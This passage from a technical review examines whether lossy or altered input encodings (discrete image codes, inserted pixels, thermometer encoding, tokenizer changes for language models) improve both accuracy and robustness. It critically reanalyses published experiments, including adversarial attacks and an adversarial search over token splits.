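Training has two stages. First, the encoder and codebook are trained without labels, together with a decoder that learns to rebuild each photo from its codes. Then the transformer is trained from scratch to classify, while the encoder stays fixed and the codebook entries continue to adjust. Training everything at once worked much worse.

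The table compares three versions of ViT-B, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet with the same data augmentation.

| Test set | Pixels only | Codes only | Codes and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary accuracy) | 78.73% | 78.67% | 79.48% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 38.15% | 48.82% | 44.77% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photos repainted in the style of paintings) | 10.39% | 22.19% | 19.38% |
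| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.60% | 39.10% | 34.59% |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) | 28.71% | 30.27% | 30.55% |
| ImageNetV2 | 67.34% | 66.52% | 68.05% |
| ImageNet-A (natural photos that classifiers often get wrong) | 16.92% | 14.77% | 17.20% |
| ImageNet-C (corruption error, lower is better) | 53.51 | 55.21 | 46.22 |

The version that used both codes and pixels improved accuracy and robustness together, doing better than the pixel version on ordinary photos and on all seven shifted tests. Its largest gain was 9 points. The main reported gain, of up to 12 points, came from the codes-only version, which did worse than the pixel version on three of the seven shifted tests.

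The pattern of gains fits the idea that codes discard texture and keep shape. When Mao and colleagues rebuilt photos from their codes, the reconstructions kept the outlines but often contained made-up fine detail. The codes failed on text, human faces, parallel lines and small objects. The failure on small objects may explain the codes-only result on ImageNet-A, where the objects tend to be small.

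Mao and colleagues also tested photos whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When a network's answer matched either the shape or the texture, the pixel version chose the shape 42% of the time and the version with codes chose it 62% of the time. People choose the shape 96% of the time.

Removing the information about each patch's position supported a similar conclusion. It lowered the pixel version's accuracy on ImageNet by only 2 points, to 76.5%, but lowered the combined version's to 56.3% and the codes-only version's to 16.3%. A single code carries little information about the class, so the network has to use the arrangement of the patches.

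### What the gain costs

The length of the pixel embedding controls a trade-off. Increasing it from 32 numbers to 128 raised ordinary accuracy from 79.5% to 80.0% but lowered accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 19.4% to 15.5%. Both versions still beat the ordinary pixel transformer on both measures, and versions with intermediate lengths may do so too.

The encoder adds 23.7 million weights, over a quarter of the transformer's own size, and has to process every photo. The extra size doesn't seem to explain the gain, because a hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a transformer, with 111 million weights in total, had only 74.9% ordinary accuracy and 25.3% accuracy on sketches. Better data augmentation could match the gain in ordinary accuracy, since one combination of standard methods gave the pixel version 79.6%, but that version got only 27.5% of sketches right.

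To test whether the discrete codes matter, Mao and colleagues replaced them with continuous features from a network with the same architecture as the encoder. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly and the gains on shifted data disappeared, which is good evidence that the extra convolutional network alone is not enough to produce them. But unless the replacement network had also learned to rebuild photos, the gains could have come from that first stage of training rather than from the discrete codes.

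The data used to train the encoder greatly aff**robustness**. Mao and colleagues trained codes-only transformers on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset than ordinary ImageNet, using encoders trained on one dataset or the other. Switching from the ImageNet encoder to the ImageNet-21K encoder reduced the corruption error from 55.3 to 45.9, while ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.4%.

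With this larger dataset, the combined version again beat the pixel version on ordinary accuracy, by 84.4% to 84.2%. It also did better on six of the seven shifted tests. The exception was ImageNet-A, where it scored 45.0% and the pixel version scored 46.6%. Mao and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all the benchmarks, but this is true only if one includes a version that also used larger photos.

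### Attacking the codes

Mao and colleagues describe discrete codes as unaffected by small changes to the input, but none of their seven tests included an adversarial attack. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked newer encoders of the same general kind. One of these, UniTok, was trained on 1.28 billion captioned images and classifies a photo by matching its codes to class names. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.3% to 0.0% under AutoAttack with a budget of only 2/255.

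The codes gave no protection because the rounding comes after the encoder. When a program rounds pixels directly, an attack with a budget of 8 steps can move a value by only 8 steps before rounding. But an encoder is a deep network, and a tiny change to the pixels can move its output past many codebook entries. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that attacks on another encoder, TiTok, changed about 125 of a photo's 128 codes on average, even when they failed to change the predicted class.

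Their own attack exploits this directly. It looks for the change δ that moves the encoder's output as far as possible, and needs no labels or knowledge of the classifier:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²

where hᵢ is the encoder's output at position i, before the codebook lookup. They then used the same attack for a form of adversarial training that changes only the encoder. The encoder learns to give an attacked photo nearly the same output that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. If the match is close enough, the lookup removes whatever difference remains.

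These are the results for UniTok on ImageNet.

| Budget during training | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 2/255 | Adversarial accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

The first step lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points and raises accuracy against the weaker attack by 31.9 points. After that, accuracy and robustness conflict again. The largest training budget gives worse results on all three measures than budgets of 8/255 or 12/255, except for a tie at 23.6%.

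In another of their experiments, adversarial training of the encoder improved both accuracy and robustness, but from a weak baseline. For a small classifier built on TiTok and tested on Imagenette, an easy subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.2% and adversarial accuracy at 2/255 rose from 0.0% to 64.4%. Another model that uses the original TiTok encoder reached 93.6% accuracy on the same dataset, and every version of the adversarial training lowered that model's accuracy.

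### Inserting constant pixels

Codebooks discard information, but in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an encoding that keeps every pixel and adds others that carry no information. They spread the pixels of a CIFAR-10 photo over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant. In their main experiment, the photo grew from 32 by 32 pixels to 160 by 160, so 96% of the pixels were constants.

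They trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. BIM is a simple ten-step attack, normally much weaker than AutoAttack.

| Input | Accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 90.47% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Inserted pixels | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Inserted pixels, reset after the attack | 95.63% | 86.25% | 60.02% |

In the first two rows, accuracy rises by 5 points, while the number of photos classified correctly under AutoAttack falls by one on a test set of 10,000. Bai and colleagues present this as an example of accuracy rising at the expense of robustness, but robustness was almost zero to begin with.

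The larger grid probably improves accuracy by giving the network more positions to work with. A standard ResNet-18 suits large photos and shrinks the width of its input 32-fold before the last layer, which reduces a CIFAR-10 photo to a single position. In earlier experiments with unmodified networks of this sort, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry Breaking in Neural Network Optimization*, found that the worse a network did on the original data, the more it gained from inserted pixels. Bai and colleagues' baseline is also low, since Bunzel lists a standard ResNet-18 at 93.02% on CIFAR-10. Against that figure, the gain would be about half as large.

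Both papers offer a different explanation, borrowed from physics. A network has many sets of weights that give the same output. For instance, swapping two of its internal units changes nothing. A constant input c adds a term w·c, with a new weight w, which the papers say breaks this symmetry and makes training easier. But the output still stays the same if the two units are swapped together with their new weights. The term also vanishes when c is zero, yet accuracy was 95.63% with the gaps filled with 0 and 95.65% with 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also found gains with random numbers, which are not constant. A useful control would be to enlarge the photo to the same size by copying each pixel. If accuracy rose as much, the constants would be irrelevant.

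The last row of the table needs careful reading because Bai and colleagues let the attack alter the whole enlarged image, then reset the inserted pixels to their constant before classifying it. Those pixels had never varied during training, so training had not limited the network's response to them, and the attack relied mostly on changing them. Resetting them removed that part of the attack, and the remaining changes to the original pixels were too weak to fool the network on most photos.

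This doesn't show that the network is robust to changes in the original pixels, because the attack did not know about the reset and had no reason to concentrate on those pixels. After the reset, the simple BIM attack did far more damage than AutoAttack, which is hard to explain if the network is robust. When each side of the photo was only twice as long, accuracy under AutoAttack after the reset was 0.00%.

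In practice, an attacker could rarely alter the inserted pixels. Someone who uploads a doctored photo controls only the original pixels, because the classifier's software adds the constant pixels afterwards. To change those, the attacker would have to break into the system and alter the image after that step but before it reaches the network. An attacker with that access could probably change the classifier's answer directly.

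The relevant test is therefore an attack on the original photo that accounts for the insertion. This would be easy to run, because each original pixel moves to a known position in the larger image. Bai and colleagues did not run it, and they say they aimed to study the network's geometry, not to offer an unbeatable defence. The network had no adversarial training, so its accuracy under such an attack would probably be close to zero, far below 86%.

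### Thermometer encoding

An earlier encoding had misled researchers in much the same way. Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column in a thermometer. With l levels, digit k of the code for a value x between 0 and 1 is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.68. A value of 0.71 becomes 1111111000.

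The idea came from the view that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes can add up. A thermometer code gives each level its own weights, so the response no longer has to be linear. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives two more reasons to expect robustness: changes too small to reach the next level have no effect, and the jumps between levels make gradients harder for an attacker to compute.

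The first of these has the same weakness as rounding. With ten levels, a perturbation of up to 8/255 can change the code of about 56% of evenly spread pixel values. The second only makes the network harder to attack by one method.

In the original results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), thermometer encoding alone gave 50% adversarial accuracy, and adding adversarial training raised this to 80%. That would still exceed the 75.28% of the most robust model in Bunzel's collection. Ordinary accuracy had to be at least as high, so there seemed to be little room for a large loss of accuracy.

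Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attack used to produce these figures was too weak. As a pixel's value changes, a thermometer digit stays constant and then jumps. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack can't use it to work out how to change the image. Buckman and colleagues had built a special attack for the codes, but it missed many harmful changes.

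Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards with the real encoding, so that they always knew its true answer. When they worked backwards to find which way to move each pixel, they replaced every digit with a smooth ramp:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66 and k = 3, the real digit is 1 and the ramp is 0.36. The ramp grows with x, so the attack can use its slope. The resulting directions are only approximately right, but they are good enough over many steps. The same trick works for plain rounding, where the attacker can ignore the rounding in the backward pass.

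| CIFAR-10 network, budget 0.031 | Original attack | Attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training on ordinary pixels | – | 47% |

The encoding alone gave no measurable protection, and combining it with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training on ordinary pixels. The original results already contained a warning sign. Adversarial photos made for a different network reduced the combined model's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the model reduced it only to 80%. More knowledge should never make an attacker weaker, so the full-knowledge attack must have been failing.

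The fall below 47% may be due to the attack used in training rather than the encoding. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the attack it trains against, and this network had trained against the weak one. Chen and colleagues' experiments give some idea of what training against a better attack might achieve. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on photos rounded to 16 levels, using attacks suited to the rounding. It had 87.65% accuracy and 47.18% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, compared with 87.25% and 45.50% for adversarial training without rounding.

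## Changing how text is split into tokens

Splitting a text into different tokens discards nothing, unlike rounding the pixels of a photo, because the tokens still spell the same text. But it can make a task easier or harder for a network to learn. Most of the experiments below use language models as classifiers by giving them multiple-choice questions and taking the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

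### How a tokeniser splits text

Most language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with a vocabulary of single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often more than 100,000 tokens.

Suppose the text contains "the" five times and "hen" three times. The most common pair is h and e, which occurs eight times, so "he" becomes a token. The next two merges join t and he into "the", and he and n into "hen". To encode a new word, the tokeniser starts from single letters and applies the same merges in the same order. For "then", it first forms t-he-n and after that the-n. The sequence t-hen also spells the word using only tokens from the vocabulary, but the tokeniser never produces it.

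The canonical tokenisation is the sequence that the tokeniser produces. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of "revolution", with a vocabulary of all the single letters plus re, ol, ution and revolution. The canonical tokenisation is one token. Other valid sequences include re-v-ol-ution and the ten separate letters. This vocabulary allows nine sequences in all, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

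A network receives each token as an arbitrary number, so the token for "revolution" doesn't show that the word starts with an r. The network has to learn that this token and the sequence re-v-ol-ution spell the same word. Ordinary training gives it little direct evidence of this, because the tokeniser splits the word the same way every time.

A typo can split a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "doctor", which is a single token for the tokenisers of Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o. Llama-3.2's tokeniser splits the misspelling "doctro" into do-ct-ro, and GPT-4o's splits it into doct-ro. Typos can also cause wrong answers without splitting a token. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of 14 models answer wrongly, although both words are single tokens.

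### Odd splits, typos and unfamiliar text

Splitting text into unusual tokens and adding typos test different things, though papers call resistance to either one "robustness". An unusual split leaves the text unchanged, so the right answer cannot change, while a typo alters the text and usually the split as well. Detecting unfamiliar text is a separate task from both.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) compared unusual splits with typos at several stages of a model's training, measuring how far each change moved the network's internal values at the end of a prompt. In most layers, both changes had less effect as training went on, but the effect of unusual splits never disappeared, and in the last layer the average movement grew. The model had partly learned, without being trained to, that different splits spell the same text.

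Typos matter more in everyday use than deliberately odd splits, because someone who types a question can't choose how the tokeniser splits it. An attacker who wants an odd split has to feed tokens to the model directly, for example by running a downloaded copy. Awkward splits can also arise by accident. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, mention prompts that stop partway through a token, which models may fail to continue properly.

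### Training on random splits

Steger and colleagues tested whether training a model on odd splits makes it resistant to them. They began with an earlier method called StochasTok, which picks a token at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text, and repeats. The split rate sets the number of splits as a fraction of the number of tokens, so at a rate of 0.5, a question of 20 tokens undergoes 10 splits.

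StochasTok cannot produce every valid token sequence, because each split cuts one token into two. For instance, it never produces re-vol-ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore also built Uniform-K, a sampler that chooses with equal probability among all the sequences with a given number of splits.

They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on the Language Game, a set of questions about words and letters, such as which of four words has the most b's. They trained it on 10,000 questions, each split into tokens in ten random ways. The test had 500 questions, so one percentage point is five questions.

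| Splits during fine-tuning | Accuracy, normal splits | Accuracy, random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok, rate 0.1 | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok, rate 0.5 | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| StochasTok, rate 1 | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| Uniform-K, rate 0.5 | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Uniform-K, rate 1 | 94.8% | 97.6% |

Random splits lowered the normally trained model's accuracy by 29.8 points. Fine-tuning on random splits at a rate of 0.5 or more removed nearly all of this loss, without lowering accuracy on normal input or requiring extra computation when the model is in use. Most of the small gains on normal input could be due to chance. In the last row, the model did better on random splits than on normal ones, probably because smaller pieces make the letters easier to count.

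Steger and colleagues also searched for the worst split. Their attack starts from the normal tokenisation, tries many nearby alternatives, keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer, and repeats. It reduced the normally trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. A model trained with Uniform-K had 69.6% accuracy under the attack, well below its accuracy on random splits. The search may also have missed worse splits.

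A much smaller model, with 50 million weights, improved on both measures on CUTE, a set of tasks that depend on letters, such as spelling a word or deleting a letter from it. Fine-tuning with Uniform-K at a rate of 1 raised the model's accuracy from 62% to 74% and its accuracy under attack from 7% to 43%.

Steger and colleagues got a different result when they used random splits from the start of training. They trained the small model from scratch on web text, once with normal splits and once with StochasTok at a rate of 0.5, and tested both versions on four general benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy with normal training, then with random-split training.

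| Benchmark | Tested on normal splits | Tested on random splits |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 37.8%, 33.0% | 27.2%, 31.2% |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 84.8%, 83.0% | 69.0%, 80.4% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 66.0%, 61.0% | 49.0%, 59.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a natural continuation) | 31.6%, 29.6% | 27.4%, 30.6% |

On every benchmark, random-split training lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 5 points and improved accuracy on random splits. Ordinary accuracy probably fell because a language model learns by predicting the next token. Training on randomly split text makes it give some probability to odd tokens that it will never need to produce, which leaves less for the normal ones. Fine-tuning can avoid this by randomly splitting only the question and leaving the answer in its normal form.

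### Random splits in worked examples

Steger and colleagues also tried a method that changes no weights. They gave a Llama model with eight billion weights ten solved examples before each question, and split the text of the examples into tokens at random. The next table compares normally split examples with examples split at a rate of 0.5. The odd splits in the test questions were much heavier, at a rate of 3.

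| Task | Normal question: normal examples, split examples | Oddly split question: normal examples, split examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language Game | 83.8%, 87.0% | 72.3%, 80.2% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52.4%, 54.0% | 47.2%, 50.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.4%, 82.0% | 80.2%, 80.5% |
| COPA | 92.0%, 92.0% | 88.2%, 88.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 78.2%, 77.6% | 73.8%, 76.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.4%, 67.4% | 65.2%, 65.7% |
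| HellaSwag | 54.8%, 54.2% | 51.2%, 51.3% |

Accuracy on both normal and oddly split questions rose on the Language Game, SocialIQA and PIQA, and neither changed on COPA. On ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, the model lost up to one point on normal questions and gained up to 2.2 points on oddly split ones. With 500 questions per task, a change of 0.6 points is three questions, so the evidence for a joint improvement on PIQA and a trade-off on HellaSwag is equally weak. A repeat that split the test questions differently also showed gains on both measures for the first three tasks, while the other four lost up to 0.9 points on normal questions.

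The Language Game gained the most on both measures. A model that receives "baby" as one token can count the b's only if it has learned how that token is spelled, while the split b-a-b-y puts the letters in the input. Examples with split words may prompt the model to use learned spelling information even when the question itself is tokenized normally. HellaSwag depends on what words mean, which familiar whole-word tokens already represent well, so splitting them has less potential to help.

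### Splits chosen to suit the task

If a model can process text split into tokens in unusual ways, a user could choose the split that suits each task. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Broken Tokens?* on a Llama-3.1 model with eight billion parameters, without training it further.

| Task | Split used | Accuracy, normal split | Accuracy, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
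| Finding words to fit an acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The way digits are grouped explains the arithmetic result. Llama's tokeniser groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100-000-0 and a group's value depends on how many digits follow it. Grouping from the right gives 1-000-000, as people write it with commas, and the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and units. The model no longer has to compute each group's place value before it can add.

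Splitting text into single characters is a poor choice for most other tasks. On 20 ordinary benchmarks, the same Llama model kept on average only 79.4% of its normal performance with single characters, and 87.7% with random splits. With single characters, its accuracy fell by 24 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 15.3 points even on CUTE, a benchmark about letters. So a task that depends on letters doesn't always benefit from this kind of splitting. The small model that improved on CUTE had been trained on broken-up words, while Llama was given them only at test time.

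More capable models tended to cope better with odd splits. A Qwen-2.5 model kept 93.4% of its performance with random splits, while the weakest of the three models, OLMo-2, kept 73.1%. Zheng and colleagues trace this ability mostly to instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to respond to requests. Before that stage, a model given text split into single characters tends to treat it as misspelled and continue it with more misspellings. On programming problems, Jain and colleagues also found a sharp improvement at this stage, though accuracy with normal splits improved too.

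### Removing leftover tokens

BPE vocabularies contain many tokens that served only as steps towards longer ones. To build "include" and "including", a tokeniser may first create "includ", which then hardly ever appears alone. A model rarely trains on such a token, so it may respond badly when a typo produces one. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "assembly" is normally a single token, but the misspelling "asssembly" is split into pieces that include the rare token "sembly".

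LiteToken removes these leftovers from a trained model's tokeniser. It looks for tokens that meet two conditions. The first concerns how often a token survives as it is:

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is the number of times the token appears in the final split of a large body of text, and F₂ is the number of times it ends up inside a longer token. If "includ" appears alone 10 times and inside longer tokens 990 times, R is 0.01. For ordinary BPE tokenisers, LiteToken requires R to be at most 0.25. It also requires the token to have predictable neighbours on at least one side. This protects useful pieces such as "re", which can come before almost anything.

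Between 4% and 10% of the English-type tokens in six widely used tokenisers met both conditions. When one of these tokens appears, LiteToken splits it into smaller pieces and merges them again without using that token. For instance, cor-ruptions becomes corruption-s. The model needs no further training, and a small model can lose 1% to 3% of its weights.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 questions, each containing one error. They scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. LiteToken raised the score of a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion weights from 79.66 to 80.16, and of a version with 32 billion weights from 83.12 to 83.30. These gains are small, even though the test favoured LiteToken because every error targeted a token that it removes.

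The gains also came with a small loss on normal text. Sun and colleagues report that spelling errors lowered the smaller model's score by 1.78% with the original tokeniser and by 0.82% with LiteToken. Combined with the scores on misspelled questions, these figures imply that LiteToken lowered the score on correctly spelled questions by 0.3 to 0.5 points, so part of the apparent gain in robustness comes from a lower starting point. On six standard benchmarks with five models, LiteToken lowered the score in 27 of 30 comparisons and left it unchanged in two. The remaining score is listed as rising from 39.38 to 72.98, but the first figure is probably a misprint, since a smaller model scored 65.93 on the same benchmark without LiteToken. Sun and colleagues describe performance as maintained because most of the losses were a few tenths of a point or less. But if LiteToken had no real effect, about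 as many scores should have risen as fallen.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

Comparing the tokenisers of released models is difficult because the models also differ in size, design and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues avoided this problem by training 14 models of about one billion weights each, with the same design and the same collection of texts in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Each model used a different existing tokeniser. Where two tokenisers shared a token, both models started with the same random numbers for it.

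The test has about 5,000 questions. Altıntaş and colleagues chose simple ones that most of the models could answer, such as the capital of France, and native speakers wrote altered versions with typos, missing accents, informal spellings and the like. The measure of robustness is the relative drop:

(clean accuracy − accuracy on altered questions) / clean accuracy

A model that goes from 80% to 60% has a relative drop of 25%. The table shows six of the 14 tokenisers.

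| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Tokens per word, mean of five languages | Clean accuracy | Mean relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 1.87 | 88% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 1.78 | 87% | 26% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 1.56 | 86% | 22% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 1.82 | 85% | 27% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 5.79 | 80% | 22% |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 4.39 | 76% | 17% |

Qwen-3's tokeniser gave the highest clean accuracy, while TokenMonster's gave the lowest and had the smallest drop. Across all 14 tokenisers, higher clean accuracy tended to go with a larger relative drop, which looks like a trade-off. The correlation is about 0.8, or about 0.6 without TokenMonster.

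However, a smaller relative drop in accuracy doesn't mean that a model answers more of the altered questions correctly. On clean English questions, the TokenMonster model had 88% accuracy and the Llama-3.2 model had 100%. Typos and similar noise reduced these by a relative 10% and 15%, to about 79% and 85%. Llama-3.2's tokeniser was therefore the better choice for noisy English, even though TokenMonster had the smallest relative drop of all 14. Robustness scores for images have the same weakness when researchers divide them by ordinary accuracy.

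Altıntaş and colleagues tried to repair the model with Gemma-2's tokeniser by converting its token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes. Its relative drop in accuracy shrank from 26% to 17%, but its clean accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. By a rough calculation, its accuracy on altered questions also fell, from about 64% to 54%.

Many of the differences between tokenisers are also too small to interpret. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 version from three random starting points, the mean drop ranged from 24% to 27%. Thirteen of the 14 tokenisers had mean drops between 22% and 27%, so only TokenMonster clearly differs from the rest.

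Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster does well because it splits a word the same way in different settings. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a capital letter or a space in front, but TokenMonster treats such variants alike. Consistent with this, capitalising the questions caused a mean drop of 14% across the tokenisers but slightly improved the TokenMonster model's results. But TokenMonster differs from the others in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

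XGLM's tokeniser gives a clearer example of robustness from a lossy encoding. Before splitting a text, it converts decorative characters, such as letters in circles, to plain ones. Such characters lowered accuracy by an average of 53% across the tokenisers but by only 11% with XGLM's, whose accuracy on clean text was close to the best. The conversion discards distinctions that hardly ever matter in these questions, but it would be harmful in a mathematics text, where it turns 10² into 102.

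### Tokenisers compared with size and training

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design matters more for robustness than model size or training length, but their own results give reasons to doubt this. They trained the Llama-3.2 version at three sizes.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Mean relative drop | Relative drop on noisy English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 78% | 26% | 20% |
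| 1 billion | 87% | 26% | 15% |
| 7 billion | 93% | 22% | 9% |

The largest model used the same tokeniser and was better on every measure. Its accuracy fell only slightly less on average, but it started from a higher clean accuracy, so it answered far more of the altered questions correctly.

The released Qwen-3 model with eight billion weights had a mean drop of 11%, compared with 26% for the one-billion-weight model that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with the same tokeniser. Their clean accuracies were almost equal, at 87% and 88%. The 15-point difference between their mean drops is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the 14 tokenisers. The released model was larger and had much more training on different data, so the comparison can't show which of these helped, but it shows that a model can become much more robust without a new tokeniser.

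### Reading single bytes

A model that reads one byte at a time avoids odd splits, because every text has exactly one valid byte sequence and an attacker has no other split to choose. A typo also changes the input less. For example, "doctro" has the same six bytes as "doctor", with the last two swapped.

In the experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, ByT5's tokeniser, which works this way, had the smallest relative drop in accuracy from English spelling and grammar errors: 4%, against a mean of 11% for the 14 tokenisers. Across all the kinds of change, though, it did no better than XGLM's, and its clean accuracy of 80% was the second lowest.

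Part of that lower accuracy may be due to seeing less text. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and a byte is a very short token, so the ByT5 version saw 100 gigabytes of text while the Llama-3.2 version saw 452. Altıntaş and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of text for four tokenisers, but not for ByT5's.

The same property makes byte-level models take a lot of computation to run. An English word takes 4.40 tokens on average with ByT5's tokeniser and 1.26 with Llama-3.2's, so the network processes about 3.5 times as many tokens for the same text. The computation needed for attention, in which the network compares each token with all the earlier ones, grows with the square of the number of tokens, so it increases about 12 times. In Farsi, the averages are 7.72 and 1.94 tokens per word.

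The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) reduces the computation that byte-level models need by grouping bytes into longer units inside the network, but it seems to lose much of their advantage in robustness. A BLT model with one billion weights had 73% clean accuracy and a mean drop of 21%, compared with 75% and 21% for the released Llama-3.2 model of that size. The one-billion-weight version of Bolmo, which also groups bytes, had a relative drop of 23% on noisy English, worse than any of the 14 models in the controlled experiment. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that grouping bytes is itself a learned form of tokenisation, and so may fail on text unlike the training data. The models' training data differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

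### Tokenisers and the detection of unfamiliar text

None of these five studies measured how well a model detects unfamiliar text, and none tested DNA sequences. They therefore do not show whether changing the tokeniser can improve both accuracy and detection.

The choice of splits could well affect detection, because a simple detector might use how surprising a text is to the model. Steger and colleagues report perplexity, which measures the average surprise per token, for their small model trained from scratch. A perplexity of 30 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

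| Splits during training | Perplexity, normal splits | Perplexity, splits at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.8 | 474.7 |
| StochasTok, rate 0.5 | 53.1 | 30.3 |

A normally trained model assigns extremely high perplexity to oddly split text even when its content is ordinary, so a detector based on perplexity would raise false alarms. A model trained on random splits instead assigns higher perplexity to normally split text than to the same text with odd splits.

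The reversal comes from averaging over tokens. Splitting at a rate of 0.5 produces about one and a half times as many tokens, and the second half of a broken word is often easy to predict. The average surprise per token is the logarithm of perplexity, so for the model trained with random splits, the total surprise for each original token is about 4.0 with normal splits and 1.5 × 3.4, or 5.1, with odd ones. For the normally trained model, the totals are 3.4 and 9.2. Random-split training therefore reduces the false signal from 5.8 to 1.1 without reversing it. A detector that compares texts with different splits should use the total surprise, or divide it by the number of bytes, which stays the same however the text is split.

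## How often one change improves both

Splitting worked examples at random improved both accuracy and resistance to odd splits on three of seven tasks. That is 43% of the tasks, but a meaningful success rate requires a set of changes chosen before anyone saw the results, a single baseline, and a report of every result, including failures.

The rate at which a change improves both accuracy and robustness should also be compared with chance. Training and testing are partly random, so even a change with no real effect moves both measures a little. If each measure is as likely to rise as to fall, and the two move independently, both will rise a quarter of the time. That is about two tasks in seven, so improving both on three of seven is weak evidence that the method helps on a typical task.

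### Fifty-five recipes against one baseline

The 56 ResNet-50 networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors* come closer to meeting these conditions. They share one design and one dataset, the original network is a natural baseline, and the supplement lists every network's accuracy and mean AUROC. None of the training recipes was tuned for detection, so the networks were probably not chosen for good detection results. The original network has 76.19% accuracy and a mean AUROC of 89.07%, and the other 55 compare with it as follows.

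| Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | 2 |
| Higher | Lower | 24 |
| Lower | Higher | 0 |
| Lower | Lower | 29 |

The two methods that improve both are AutoAugment (77.52% and 89.54%) and AugMix (77.63% and 89.72%). The same two improve both when FPR95 is the metric. AutoAugment searches for the combination of standard image changes, such as rotations, that gives the highest accuracy on held-out photos.

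If the 26 recipes that raised accuracy had been equally likely to raise or lower AUROC, about 13 would have raised it. Only two did, which is far too few to attribute to chance, even though the recipes share ingredients such as mixup and so aren't independent trials. Recipes that improve on the original accuracy tend to make detection worse on average over the 21 detectors, but the count could differ for a single detector.

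The two successes are also small. AutoAugment raised AUROC by 0.47 points, while two similar methods with the same training length, Fast AutoAugment and RandAugment, each lowered it by about 0.3. A second network with ordinary training (an attack budget of zero) scored 0.17 points below the original. AutoAugment's gain could be partly chance, since there was only one network per recipe.

The count depends on the baseline. One MoCo v3 network in the same supplement, which learned its features without labels in only 100 passes through the data, has 68.99% accuracy and a mean AUROC of 84.11%. Of the other 55 networks, 36 improve on it in both measures, but no network improves on AugMix in both.

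### PixMix and its rivals

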